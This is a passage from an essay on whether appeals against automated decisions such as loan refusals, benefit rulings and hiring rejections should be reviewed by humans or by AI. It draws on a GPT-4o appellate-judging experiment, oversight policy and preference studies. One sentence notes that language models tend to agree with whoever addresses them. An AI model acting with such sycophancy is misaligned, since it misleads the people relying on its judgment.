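Volokh was imagining software that did not yet exist. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an appeal in a war crimes case and judged that it wrote opinions any lawyer would find coherent and familiar. They did not run a blind panel, so this does not count as a pass.

### Appeals that nobody would otherwise hear

The simplest argument for automated review is that human reviewers are expensive. Nevada has planned to have a language model draft rulings on unemployment benefits from the hearing transcript and documents, with a human referee approving or revising each one. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) criticizes the plan and quotes its aim of cutting the work from three hours to five minutes.

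Suppose a reviewer's time costs a lender $40 an hour, so three hours cost $120 and five minutes cost a little over $3. A lender that expects to earn $80 on a small loan will not spend $120 reconsidering it unless the law requires it. It might well spend $3, and a system that needed no referee could cost even less. For small claims, the choice may therefore be between an automated reviewer and no reviewer. Volokh similarly says that a mediocre AI lawyer may be better than no lawyer for someone who can afford nothing else.

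The argument from cost is weaker when more is at stake. Few people would accept that a machine should decide a murder appeal because judges are expensive. Even for small loans, the lender itself decides what it can afford, so when it calls human review too expensive, it may only mean that it would rather not pay.

An automated reviewer can also take appeals at any hour, and in languages that nobody at the lender speaks. Volokh notes that courts struggle to find good interpreters, and cites a study of medical appointments in which even professional interpreters had an error rate of 25 per cent. He warns that translation software might work badly with some accents or choose the more incriminating meaning of an ambiguous word. Applicants are safer if they can check the translation.

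Some people may find it easier to tell a machine about an illness or a debt. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy program whose users said they did not feel judged, and suggests that a similar system could spare welfare claimants some of the stigma of applying.

Reviewers can lose patience with long submissions. In the war crimes experiment, the lower court's judgment was about 164,000 words long, and the human judges in an earlier version had an hour to decide the whole appeal. Three of the 31 judges chose a result that contradicted their own written reasons. Posner and Saran never found the model doing this. But the judgment was also too long for GPT-4o, so the model worked from its own summary, and a summary can omit the detail an appeal depends on. Newer models can process much longer documents, but an appellant still needs to know whether the reviewer read the whole submission or only a summary.

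### Influence of the wrong kind

Appellants want influence, but some of the influence people have over a human reviewer is unfair to everyone else. Volokh lists things that may sway a judge, including good looks, height, charisma, friendship with a lawyer, and a sympathetic but legally irrelevant life story. At the bank, a reviewer may overlook the two missing points for an applicant with an easy manner who rings six times, but not for a shy applicant with the same score who rings once.

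The war crimes experiment offers some evidence of this. The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn designed it to vary whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction. The 31 US federal judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o mostly followed the earlier ruling, and the defendant's character made no clear difference. When the ruling supported the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the model upheld it in all 25 runs, while most of the judges voted to overturn it. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons. Defenders of human review worry that a machine's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and these judges seem to have had the same problem.

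Posner and Saran do not conclude that the model was the better judge. Law students in the experiment had also followed the earlier ruling, and few people would want students as judges. Lawyers disagree about whether judges should depart from the rules when the result seems wrong. The sample of thirty-one judges was also small, and the defendant's remorse might have had some bearing on his intent.

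The model's resistance to sympathy also has a drawback. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, and it still treated the two defendants alike. This is unlikely to hurt an appellant who wants a fact corrected, but the applicant who is still two points short after every correction would gain nothing by appealing to such a reviewer.

Automation may also replace one unfair advantage with another. Volokh points out that litigants who could run the judging program themselves might submit thousands of versions of a case until they found wording that won. Rich litigants already rehearse before mock juries, but software would make rehearsal much more thorough. A lender could prevent this by keeping its program private, but outsiders would then find it harder to check for bias. Persistent appellants may also still have an advantage, because language models tend to agree with the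 person addressing them, which researchers call sycophancy.

### The same answer, right or wrong

An automated reviewer can treat like cases alike by applying one standard to every file. It is also easier to test than a human judge, who can't be made to forget a case. Volokh suggests giving a program the same case twice, with only the person's race or sex changed, and clearing the first version from its memory before the second run.

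Language models are less consistent than this suggests. In 25 runs on identical papers, with an unsympathetic defendant and an earlier ruling that supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction 24 times and overturned it once. Posner and Saran had chosen a setting that allowed some random variation, to imitate the variety among judges. A lender could turn this setting down, but otherwise an applicant might lose an appeal that would have succeeded on another run.

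A perfectly consistent reviewer makes the same mistake every time. A program that wrongly treats illness as irrelevant will harm every applicant who has been ill, whereas an employee with the same fault will harm only those whose files reach her desk. Volokh considers this one of the more serious dangers of automated judging, since a single program might decide most of the cases in a jurisdiction.

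In principle, a repeated error is easier to find and fix. For this reason, Huq prefers reforming a system centrally to trying to improve how thousands of officials behave. But somebody has to look for the pattern. Each applicant sees only one refusal, and the lender that has the records of all of them may have little interest in checking.

### When the reviewer shares the error

The case for automated review is weakest when the reviewer resembles the system that made the decision. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 100 of every 1,000 applicants, and all 100 appeal. If the reviewer upholds 10 per cent of those refusals, 10 of them are still wrongly refused. A reviewer that makes many of the same mistakes as the model might uphold 80 per cent, leaving 80 wrongly refused.

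The number of errors that remain after review is the number of original errors multiplied by the chance that the reviewer gets those cases wrong. The reviewer's accuracy across all cases can be very misleading. If the second reviewer also looked at the other 900 files and got them all right, it would be correct 92 per cent of the time but would still leave most of the original errors uncorrected.

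The two systems can share an error in several ways. They may use the same record, in which case a missed payment listed by mistake will affect both. The lender may have trained the reviewer on the lender's past decisions, and so taught it to repeat them. Even systems from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

Volokh proposes that several companies write separate programs that vote on each decision, with unanimity or a large majority required. Engineers use this method when a single failure would be too dangerous. He would have governments use grants and competition law to keep several designs available. Voting should help with faults specific to one design, but not with the missed payment, because five programs that read the same false record will all report that the payment is missing.

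A human reviewer who looked only at that record would agree with them. The bank statement breaks the link between the first error and the second, so a reviewer of either kind must be able to receive new evidence and believe it over the lender's records. A person may still have an advantage when the shared fault lies in the reasoning, because a person is less likely to have the same blind spots as a model. That advantage disappears if the person defers to the score.

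Cheap review can also make the first decision worse. Huq observes that automation lowers the cost of each use of government power and so encourages more of it. Similarly, a lender might stop checking its records because it expects the appeal system to catch any mistakes. This is a prediction about incentives, but if it is right, even a perfect reviewer could leave more people wrongly refused. Suppose that a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year and one in five appeals. The reviewer corrects 200 refusals and 800 stand. If carelessness doubles the wrongful refusals and the same share of people appeal, the reviewer corrects 400 and 1,600 stand, though the lender could present the doubled number of successful appeals as an improvement.

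A human appeals department could tempt a lender in the same way, but its cost gives the lender a reason to keep the number of appeals down. The right to a well-calibrated decision that Huq proposes would be more useful here than any appeal, because it would also protect people who never appeal.

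## The case for combined review and for fixing the procedure first

A human reviewer with no power over the score can't help the loan applicant, and neither can an automated reviewer that rereads the same false record. People who hold a third position conclude that, before debating whether the reviewer should be a human or a machine, we should ask what the reviewer can change, whether the reviewer is independent of whoever made the first decision, what evidence the reviewer sees, and whether the appellant gets an answer. This approach allows several combinations of people and software.

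The case of Michigan's unemployment agency shows how much the procedure matters. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system the agency used to detect benefit fraud. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, charged those who did not reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. Human review seems to have helped a good deal, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44 per cent error rate is still disgraceful. Many of the accused also did not know they had anything to answer, a problem that neither a human nor an automated reviewer could have fixed.

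Crootof and her colleagues complain that regulators tend to "slap a human in it" without deciding what the human is for. They identify nine possible purposes, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting dignity, taking the blame, slowing things down and keeping somebody in a job. A bank employee who explains a score she cannot change serves as a link between the lender and the applicant, but the applicant reasonably thinks she is there to correct errors.

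### An untested assumption

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance and other official documents that call for people to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, and twelve of those expressly let the person affected ask for a human to intervene afterwards. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" but give no way to tell whether it is.

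All these policies assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that most research contradicts this assumption and that policymakers rarely cite evidence for it. If he is right, the policies may do harm, because an agency can win acceptance for a poor system by promising human oversight.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

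Green also thinks that oversight rules shift blame down to the people using the system. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen the system.

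Most of this concerns officials who consult an algorithm while making a decision. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal. He also expects reviewers to override algorithms badly, though much of his evidence, like the probation studies Huq cites, concerns predictions rather than corrections of fact.

Green argues that institutions should justify a system before they use it. An agency would first rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the system is, then ask how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted. Software can do most of the work if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, but people should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people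 should decide by default, and the agency should add an algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it helps them.

The agency would also have to show that its staff can oversee the system. Green suggests testing this in laboratory experiments, first with ordinary people and then with practitioners, and monitoring it once the system is in use. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, much as departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, need the city council's permission to use surveillance technology.

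Green designed his test for whole government decisions, but it also works on the separate requests within an appeal. Matching a bank statement to a payment record needs almost no discretion, so a lender could leave it to reliable software. Deciding whether to overlook two missing points depends almost entirely on discretion, so a person should do it.

### The parts of a right to contest

Even if the lender passes Green's test, the applicant still needs some way to challenge the refusal. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right modelled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They distinguish versions of the right in two ways. Lawmakers can set detailed rules in advance, such as deadlines and forms, or state a general standard and leave others to work out the details. Lawmakers can also create only a procedure, or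 add grounds on which a person is entitled to win.

Under only a general standard, the lender could decide that a comment box was enough. A rule might give the applicant 30 days to complain and the lender 14 days to reply. If the right were purely procedural, the lender could satisfy it by refusing the complaint on day 14. A right to have false entries removed would require the reviewer to remove the missed payment if that entry were false.

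*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) reports that Kaminski and Urban want notice of the decision, an explanation, an opportunity for human review and a process for correcting mistakes. They therefore care who reviews the appeal, but human review is one of four safeguards they want. The article also proposes putting the burden of proof on the operator, so the lender would have to show that its refusal was sound.

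An appellant also needs a way to reach the reviewer, and people who agree on the principle can be vague about this. The responses to Australia's draft ethics framework called for one, but Lyons and colleagues found that none described it, not even whether people would apply by computer or by letter.

Another part of the procedure is the standard of review, meaning how strong a case the appellant must make. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and requires only a serious possibility of error to start one. The distinction matters to a loan applicant who suspects a false entry but can't prove it, because the proof could only come from the file that the lender would open during a review.

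*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds conditions that are mostly about power. A company's appeal unit should be structurally separate from the people who made the decision, with an outside body such as an ombudsman or tribunal above it. The company should not choose which cases the reviewers may hear or which records they may see. Reviewers should have to respond to substantial points, and silence should not count as a refusal. The article warns that without such arrangements, appeals teach people that "process" is a performance. Almost none of these conditions requires a human, although a lender might struggle to convince anyone that software it owns is structurally separate from it.

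### Four ways to divide the work

In the most familiar combination, software reviews the appeal first and a person is available to anyone unhappy with the result. For example, White House guidance quoted in Bellovin's *Contestability* required federal agencies to provide human consideration through a "fallback and escalation system" where practicable. The software handles the bank statement, correcting the record in seconds, and a person handles the doctor's letter. Appellants can talk to a person only late in the process, and only if they ask. Their influence depends on what the software may do by itself. A cautious lender could let it grant appeals but leave final rejections to a person.

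A case can be escalated to a human reviewer without the appellant asking. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit program that checks each decision of a hiring system and sends suspicious rejections to a person before they become final. The program estimates how many points a candidate lost because of details that stand in for a protected characteristic such as race or sex. The candidate doesn't need to know that anything went wrong. But an audit finds only the kinds of error it was designed to detect, and this one would not catch a missed payment recorded in error.

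In another design, a person hears the appeal with an algorithm's recommendation available. The reviewer can talk to the applicant and change the result, but the recommendation may have influenced the reviewer before the conversation begins. The Dutch data protection authority warned in 2025 that people tend to anchor their decisions on whatever they read first, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reports. The design also makes a refusal harder to challenge a second time because, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out, the applicant has to understand both what the model recommended and how the reviewer interpreted it.

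A lender can avoid this by having the reviewer decide without seeing the score or the first result. What the applicant says is then most likely to affect the decision, because the reviewer isn't weighing it against a score. The reviewer is also less likely to repeat the model's mistakes, unless those mistakes are in the records she reads. This is the most expensive design, and it discards whatever the model got right. As a compromise, the reviewer can write down a provisional decision before looking at the recommendation. Green, despite his doubts about oversight, cites experiments in which this order improved the results.

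The last design reverses the usual arrangement by having software take the appellant's account and a person decide. The software could ask the loan applicant when the illness began, request the recovery date missing from the letter, and give a reviewer an organised case. The applicant can explain the case at any hour without being rushed, but the software can't grant the loan. The applicant's influence on the decision therefore depends on how faithfully the software passes the case on.

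The American Arbitration Association runs a similar process for construction disputes argued entirely on paper. Its AI arbitrator summarises each side's submissions, and the parties check the summaries. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that parties often feel a judge or arbitrator has misunderstood their evidence or arguments, and that this step lets them find out. The AI then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, the association trained the tool on more than 1,500 of its cases and reports that in early tests it cut the time to resolution by 20 to 25 per cent and costs by at least 35 per cent.

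Having the parties check the summary improves on the war crimes experiment, in which GPT-4o relied on a summary that nobody had corrected. However, the dialogue covers what a party said, not who should win. The AAA tells users that they do not see the draft award, but the human arbitrator does, so this design has the same weakness as any other in which a person starts from a recommendation. The process is also voluntary, and two construction firms in a contract dispute are better placed to spot a bad summary than someone who has been refused a loan.

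### A person whom few people reach

Escalation can become a barrier to human review, because a lender saves money each time an appellant gives up and so has a reason to make the option hard to find. In *Analog Privilege*, Levesque (2024) argues that well-off people already have ways to avoid automated systems and deal with humans instead. She quotes a parent who says that child welfare systems flag poor families who seek publicly funded mental health care, while parents who pay a private therapist for the same conditions go undetected. Similarly, a lender's richest customers can probably already contact a manager directly.

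Suppose that 1,000 wrongly refused applicants appeal to a lender, whose software corrects 600 of the refusals. One in four of the other 400 applicants asks for human review, and the reviewers correct 80 per cent of those cases, which is 80 refusals. The other 320 applicants remain wrongly refused. If the lender had sent all 400 cases to equally good reviewers without waiting for applicants to ask, the reviewers would have corrected 320 and left 80.

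Automatic escalation is therefore a good reply to the objection, but it would bring back much of the cost that automation was meant to save. The lender can't tell which applicants the software rightly turned down, so it would have to escalate their cases too.

### A final say in name only

An applicant whose appeal reaches a person may find that the person habitually agrees with the computer. In *Technological Due Process*, the law professor Danielle Citron observes that hearing officers tend to presume that a computer system is infallible. But Adam Samaha, cited by AUSPUBLAW, argues that rubber-stamping can sometimes be a sensible way for overworked officials to reach decent decisions at a tolerable cost. Generative AI can now supply the reasons as well as the result, which makes rubber-stamping much harder to recognise. An organisation may also be slow to end the practice, since even nominal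 human scrutiny can make a procedure seem fairer.

Defenders of combined review reply that this is a design fault, and that it could largely be fixed by giving reviewers time, authority, access to the record and a first look at the case without the recommendation. They would need to check whether these changes work, most obviously by measuring how often reviewers disagree with the machine. Some official guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated, but Green points out that a high rate of disagreement proves little if the disagreements are mistaken. A lender could learn more by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they wrongly overturn.

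Green replies, more fundamentally, that a lender shouldn't use a model that needs constant correction. He argues that even a perfect reviewer would make it harder for critics to say that a system should not exist.

### Something for the individual to invoke

Reforming the whole system can leave individuals with no right or procedure they can use in their own case. For example, the applicant who scored 55 this morning gains little from a report the lender published last year.

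There is still a serious case for putting the system first. In *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, Solove (2023) argues that privacy laws often rely on individual rights to do more than they can. American courts decide how much procedure someone is due partly by weighing its cost against the errors it would prevent, and Citron thinks this test works badly for software. If it costs $200,000 to work out why a model goes wrong, and each wrongful refusal costs the borrower $500, no single appeal could justify the expense, but 1,000 wrongful refusals would cost borrowers $500,000.

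Kaminski and Urban answer that the individual right comes "in addition" to regulation of the whole system. The two can also help each other. Challenging one decision can uncover an error that affects many people, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes, provided somebody keeps track. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes that organisations publish a register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting changes to the rules. If 40 people in a month complained that payments they had made were recorded as missed, the lender would have good reason to examine its records and correct the files of people who never complained.

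Some problems never lead to an appeal because no single applicant can see them. Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, describe a shift in privacy and AI law towards involving affected groups in governing these systems. A patients' organisation might notice that a lender's model has no field for illness long before any one borrower does. But the organisation couldn't get an individual applicant's refusal reversed, so applicants still need to be able to appeal.

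### Where the positions part

No experiment will settle whether respect requires recognition by another human being. Much of the rest of the disagreement turns on questions that evidence can help to answer:

- What do appellants want from a reviewer? If they mainly want a mistake corrected, a fast machine may serve them well. If they want leniency or someone to answer for the decision, it may not.
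- Do people feel heard by a machine? A design in which software takes the appellant's statement depends on this, and so does any claim that an automated appeal offers voice.
- Do machines weigh arguments well? An automated reviewer has to change its decision for a good reason and hold firm against a bad one, however confidently the appellant puts it.
- Do humans weigh arguments any better? The case for a human final say is much weaker if reviewers defer to the first decision, or if the result depends on who opens the file.
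- What do real appeal systems deliver? The answer includes how many people appeal, how long they wait, whether anyone responds to what they said, and how often the decision changes.

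## What people who appeal want from a human reviewer

*AppealMod* (2023), a paper on the workload of volunteer moderators, reports that many of the social media users Vaccaro and colleagues studied explicitly asked for a human review when they appealed against moderation decisions. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues found no difference in how fair people thought the various appeal processes were. A request for a human is therefore a poor guide to what the person expects the reviewer to do.

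In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) had people think aloud about automated decisions, and participants raised different complaints. One found it "impersonal" for a machine to judge someone on data points, another complained that there was "no sense of negotiation", and a third missed the chance of "human interaction". A loan applicant who wants to negotiate is asking for influence, while one who misses the interaction is asking for dialogue. An applicant who finds the process impersonal may object to a machine making the decision, however well it responds to what they say.

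Lyons and colleagues suggest that distrust may also motivate some of the calls for human review in the responses to Australia's draft ethics framework. Someone who simply distrusts the lender's model might be content with a different machine, such as the "trusted third party algorithm" that the legal scholar Marco Almada proposed for automatic review.

### How a choice experiment works

Asking people whether they would like a human reviewer is a bad way to find out how much they want one, because they can say yes without giving anything up. In a choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment, they have to give up something else to choose a human reviewer.

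Suppose researchers show the loan applicant two ways of reviewing the refusal. In the first, a person reads the file, the applicant cannot add anything, and the answer takes four weeks. In the second, software reads the file, the applicant can explain the illness, and the answer comes tonight. An applicant who picks the second gives up a human reviewer for a say and a quick answer, but one choice doesn't show which of those two mattered. The researchers therefore show many people many pairs and set each feature at random. On average, processes with a human reviewer are then as fast and as open to participation as processes without one, so if people still choose the human ones more often, the reviewer must be the reason.

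The main calculation is a subtraction. If people choose 57 per cent of the processes with a human reviewer and 43 per cent of those with an automated one, the effect of the human reviewer is 14 percentage points, or 0.14 on the probability scale that researchers normally use. They call this difference the average marginal component effect.

An effect of 0.14 is larger than it looks. If half of all processes have a human reviewer, then in half of the pairs both processes have the same kind of reviewer, so the reviewer can't affect the choice. In the other pairs, people must have chosen the process with a human reviewer 64 per cent of the time to produce the overall rates of 57 per cent for human review and 43 per cent for automated review.

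The 64 per cent average reflects both how many people prefer each kind of reviewer and how strongly they prefer it, so it does not mean that 64 per cent of people prefer a human. Suppose 40 people in every 100 always choose the human, while the other 60 mildly prefer software and choose the human in only 40 per cent of the mixed pairs, usually because that process is faster. The human would still be chosen 64 per cent of the time (40 plus 24), although most people would prefer software.

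The result also depends on the options the researchers offer. Speed will seem unimportant if people choose between waiting one day and two, but very important if they choose between one day and a year. So a ranking of features holds only for the versions people saw.

### The reviewer's identity against participation and speed

Lyons, Miller, Velloso and colleagues applied this method to appeals in 2022. They varied who reviews the decision, whether the person affected can participate, and how long the review takes. People preferred a human reviewer, but rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type of review and its speed than to the reviewer's identity, according to Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's (2026) summary of the study in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*

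This is evidence against the view that a right to a human is the core of a right to appeal. A lender that hired a human reviewer but gave the applicant no way to explain the illness and took months to reply would have provided the feature that mattered least to the borrowers in this experiment. They might still reject a machine if it were only slightly faster. But when people chose directly between having a say and having a human reviewer, the human mattered less than one might expect from how often people ask for one.

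Suppose the loan applicant asks for a human who will decide the matter afresh and discuss it with them, at little cost. Neither a fresh decision nor a discussion requires a human by definition. A reviewer who starts again gives the appellant's evidence a better chance than one who only checks whether the first decision was reasonable, because the first result carries less weight. A discussion gives the appellant a chance to notice and correct a misunderstanding. The applicant is therefore asking for influence and dialogue as well as a person. These wishes conflict with the wish for low cost, since a long conversation with someone who reconsiders the whole file is about the most expensive review an organisation could offer. Appellants would find it harder to choose between a cheap machine that talks and an expensive human who talks than to ask for everything they want.

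### The hope of moving the reviewer

*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes a theory of why people care whether a human or an algorithm reviews their appeal. Under this theory, people affected by a decision want control over how it is made, to improve their chances of a favorable outcome. They prefer a human reviewer because they expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm, which seems to give them more control.

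The theory applies Thibaut and Walker's idea of indirect control to the choice of reviewer.

An online study tested whether people choose human reviewers in order to gain control. It measured desire for control, a personality trait that describes how much someone wants to be in charge of events in their own life. People with a greater desire for control preferred human review more strongly, as would be expected if they choose it to gain control.

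The finding supports the theory, but it is a correlation. People who want control may also differ in other ways, such as trusting computers less or having had worse experiences with them. Those differences could produce the link even if people had never considered which reviewer was easier to influence.

The reasons people gave are more direct evidence. Lyons, Miller and Velloso found that people valued interaction with a reviewer because it let them influence the decision and ensured that they were understood. An applicant who explains the illness over the phone may hope to change the result, but may also want to be sure the reviewer understands that the illness is over. The applicant can tell from the reviewer's next question. A web form with a comment box doesn't give the applicant this reassurance, even when whoever reads the comment understands it.

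Being understood can help people change the decision, because a reviewer who has misread the doctor's letter is unlikely to be persuaded by it. But some people may want the reviewer to understand their situation even if the answer stays the same. The 1990 voice experiment suggests that some do, since speaking too late to change the decision still made the procedure seem fairer.

If the theory is right, it complicates the case for human review. Appellants would be choosing the reviewer who seems most likely to say yes. That is sensible for them, but it gives an institution no reason to think that this reviewer decides better. The applicant with the bank statement and the applicant who can rely only on charm would both choose the human. Their preference would also rest on a prediction about humans and machines that could be wrong. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*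 (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers traced the preference for humans to the same belief, that people are easier to convince, and also to the human ability to consider things that can't be quantified.

### What 1,919 job seekers chose

In the largest recent experiment, which concerned hiring, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States to imagine that an automated system would screen their applications. Each person chose eight times between two systems, picking the one they would rather have evaluate them. The researchers published their hypotheses and methods before examining the data, so they could not choose an analysis afterwards to get the results they wanted.

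The systems varied randomly in six ways. The AI might decide alone, screen applicants before a human decided among those who passed, or make suggestions to a human who decided. The system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. It might or might not include a meaningful explanation, a human evaluation on request from the start, human re-review after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias. The table gives Wang and colleagues' estimates of how each feature affected the probability that someone would choose the system.

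| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the probability of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 0.287 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 0.257 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, instead of 30% | 0.285 |
| Human re-review available after a rejection | 0.156 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 0.129 |
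| Meaningful explanation of the decision | 0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | 0.068 |

Including a human raised the probability by 0.272, averaged over the two arrangements that did so. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent raised it by 0.285, a statistically indistinguishable amount. That cut would spare 200 of every 1,000 qualified applicants a mistaken rejection. Job seekers gave about the same weight to having a human make the decision, though nobody had told them what the human would do differently.

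Human re-review had a smaller effect, but 0.156 is still substantial. It implies that people chose a system with re-review over one without it about 66 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, they chose a system with a human decision-maker over one in which the AI decided alone about 77 per cent of the time.

The bias audit came last. Wang and colleagues had predicted this, because an individual applicant can't use an audit to get a second look.

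These results conflict less than they seem to with the 2022 study, in which the reviewer's identity mattered less than the type and speed of the review. In the hiring experiment, the large effect came from having a human make the original decision, whereas Lyons and colleagues asked about the person who reviews a decision. Lyons and colleagues also told people whether they could participate. The hiring experiment did not specify this, so a job seeker who read "human decides" could imagine a conversation, a sympathetic listener or a careful reading of the whole application. Some of the 0.272 effect may come from what job seekers imagined.

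### An appeal worth the same at every error rate

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether people value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes. If so, people should value an appeal more when there are more mistakes to correct.

At an error rate of 10 per cent, the system wrongly rejects 100 of every 1,000 qualified applicants; at 30 per cent, it wrongly rejects 300. If re-review corrected half of these errors, it would help 50 applicants in the first case and 150 in the second, three times as many. If the appeal's effect on people's choices grew in proportion to the number helped and still averaged 0.156, it would be about 0.08 at the lowest error rate and about 0.23 at the highest.

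Wang and colleagues found no such increase. That alone would have been weak evidence, because a study can miss a real effect if it has too few people or too much random variation. So before looking at the data, they decided to treat any change from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.05 as negligible. They then checked whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the change lay inside that range. For human re-review it did, and it would have done so with a limit of 0.03. The interval for the option of a human from the start was also within the 0.03 limit, and the interval for the bias audit was within the 0.05 limit.

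The error rate was among the strongest influences on people's choices, and 92 per cent correctly said afterwards that it had varied, so they had not simply overlooked it. They cared about both wrongful rejections and being able to appeal, but valued the two separately. This is hard to explain if people value appeals only as a way to correct errors.

A comparison of two kinds of human decision-maker also suggests that people did not want a human in order to catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI only suggests, the human can see the applications that it would reject. When the AI screens first, the human never sees them and so cannot reverse the rejections. People preferred the first arrangement by 0.030, but the gap was practically the same at every error rate. If they had wanted a human to catch mistakes, the gap should have grown as the AI made more of them.

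The value of having a human decide was 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20 per cent and 0.239 at 30 per cent. The drop at 30 per cent runs against the error-correction account, which predicts a rise. But the drop is not reliable evidence, because it is no longer statistically significant when the researchers measure effects as odds instead of percentage points.

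Wang and colleagues say the results are consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake, perhaps because it shows respect for the applicant. They add that the experiment cannot identify the reason. People may have doubted that re-review would work at a company whose system made so many mistakes, which could have cancelled out the greater need for it. They may also have taken the offer of re-review as a sign that the system was better than the stated figure. Or they may have assumed that the stated figure already included any corrections made on review, in which case re-review would not improve on it.

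Another, more self-interested explanation fits the theory that people want influence. Rejected applicants want the job whether or not the rejection was a mistake, and a re-review gives them another chance of getting it even if the first decision was sound. Applicants who think this way have no reason to value an appeal more when the system errs more often. The flat result is therefore evidence against the idea that people want appeals only to correct errors, but it doesn't show whether they want respect or a second try.

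The experiment also cannot show whether a human or a machine should do the second review. The job seekers saw either "human re-review after rejection" or no re-review, never automated re-review. The 0.156 therefore combines the value of having any appeal with whatever value a human adds, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The human would account for little of the 0.156 if job seekers would have valued an automated appeal at 0.14, but for most of it if they would have valued one at 0.02.

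Human re-review does not seem to be just a substitute for a human decision-maker, though the evidence is indirect. If people mainly wanted re-review so that a human would look at their application at some point, it should have been worth most when the AI decided alone. Wang and colleagues instead found that it was worth slightly more (0.025) when a human was already involved. That difference disappears when they measure effects as odds, so the safest reading is that re-review was worth roughly the same either way.

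### Surveys in which people choose the algorithm

Other surveys have found very different preferences. In *Worse Than Human?* (2022), the law professors Jane Bambauer and Michael Risch asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm for various decisions about their own lives. People chose the algorithm 52.2 per cent of the time, according to a Brookings summary, *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*. Cost, speed and accuracy strongly affected the choice, while concerns about access to sensitive data made no meaningful difference.

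Two other findings qualify that slim majority. People favoured the human more when the stakes were higher, and they tended to stay with whichever decision-maker they had by default. The second finding matters for the design of appeal systems. If a lender sent every appeal to software unless the person asked for a human, it could cite the many people who never asked as evidence that they were content with software, when their choice would partly reflect the default.

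In *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), Schaap and colleagues report three experiments in which a total of 841 people compared an algorithm with a human for financial and romantic decisions. They start from the idea that people who hand a decision to an algorithm give up some control in return for a better outcome. Schaap described earlier work in AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023). People who learned that the algorithm had a higher chance of success were much more likely to choose it, and Schaap wrote that for many of them the decision was "yet another cost-benefit analysis".

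These people still cared about control. In an example about buying shares, they accepted the algorithm more readily if they could see its choices before it invested the money. An automated reviewer could similarly let the loan applicant keep some control, without a human deciding anything, by showing the applicant its draft decision and inviting corrections.

Sele and Chugunova (2022) found in *Putting a Human in the Loop* that 66 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they had to delegate the decision completely.

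These results rule out any general human dislike of being judged or advised by machines. They carry less weight for appeals, because someone choosing how to invest money has not yet had a bad experience with the algorithm, whereas a loan applicant who appeals has just been refused by one and believes it was wrong. Wang and colleagues cite well-known experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, which is what an appellant thinks has happened. The stakes in an appeal are also often high, and Bambauer and Risch's respondents favoured humans more when the stakes were high.

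An investor and an appellant also want different things from the decision-maker. A person choosing shares gains from an accurate forecast whatever it predicts, whereas an appellant gains from an accurate decision only if it grants the appeal. The applicant with the false entry in the payment record should therefore be happy with the most accurate reviewer available, but the applicant who was correctly scored two points short should not. If people in the second position still prefer a human, that isn't evidence that they dislike algorithms in general.

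### Wanting a human or wanting what a human allows

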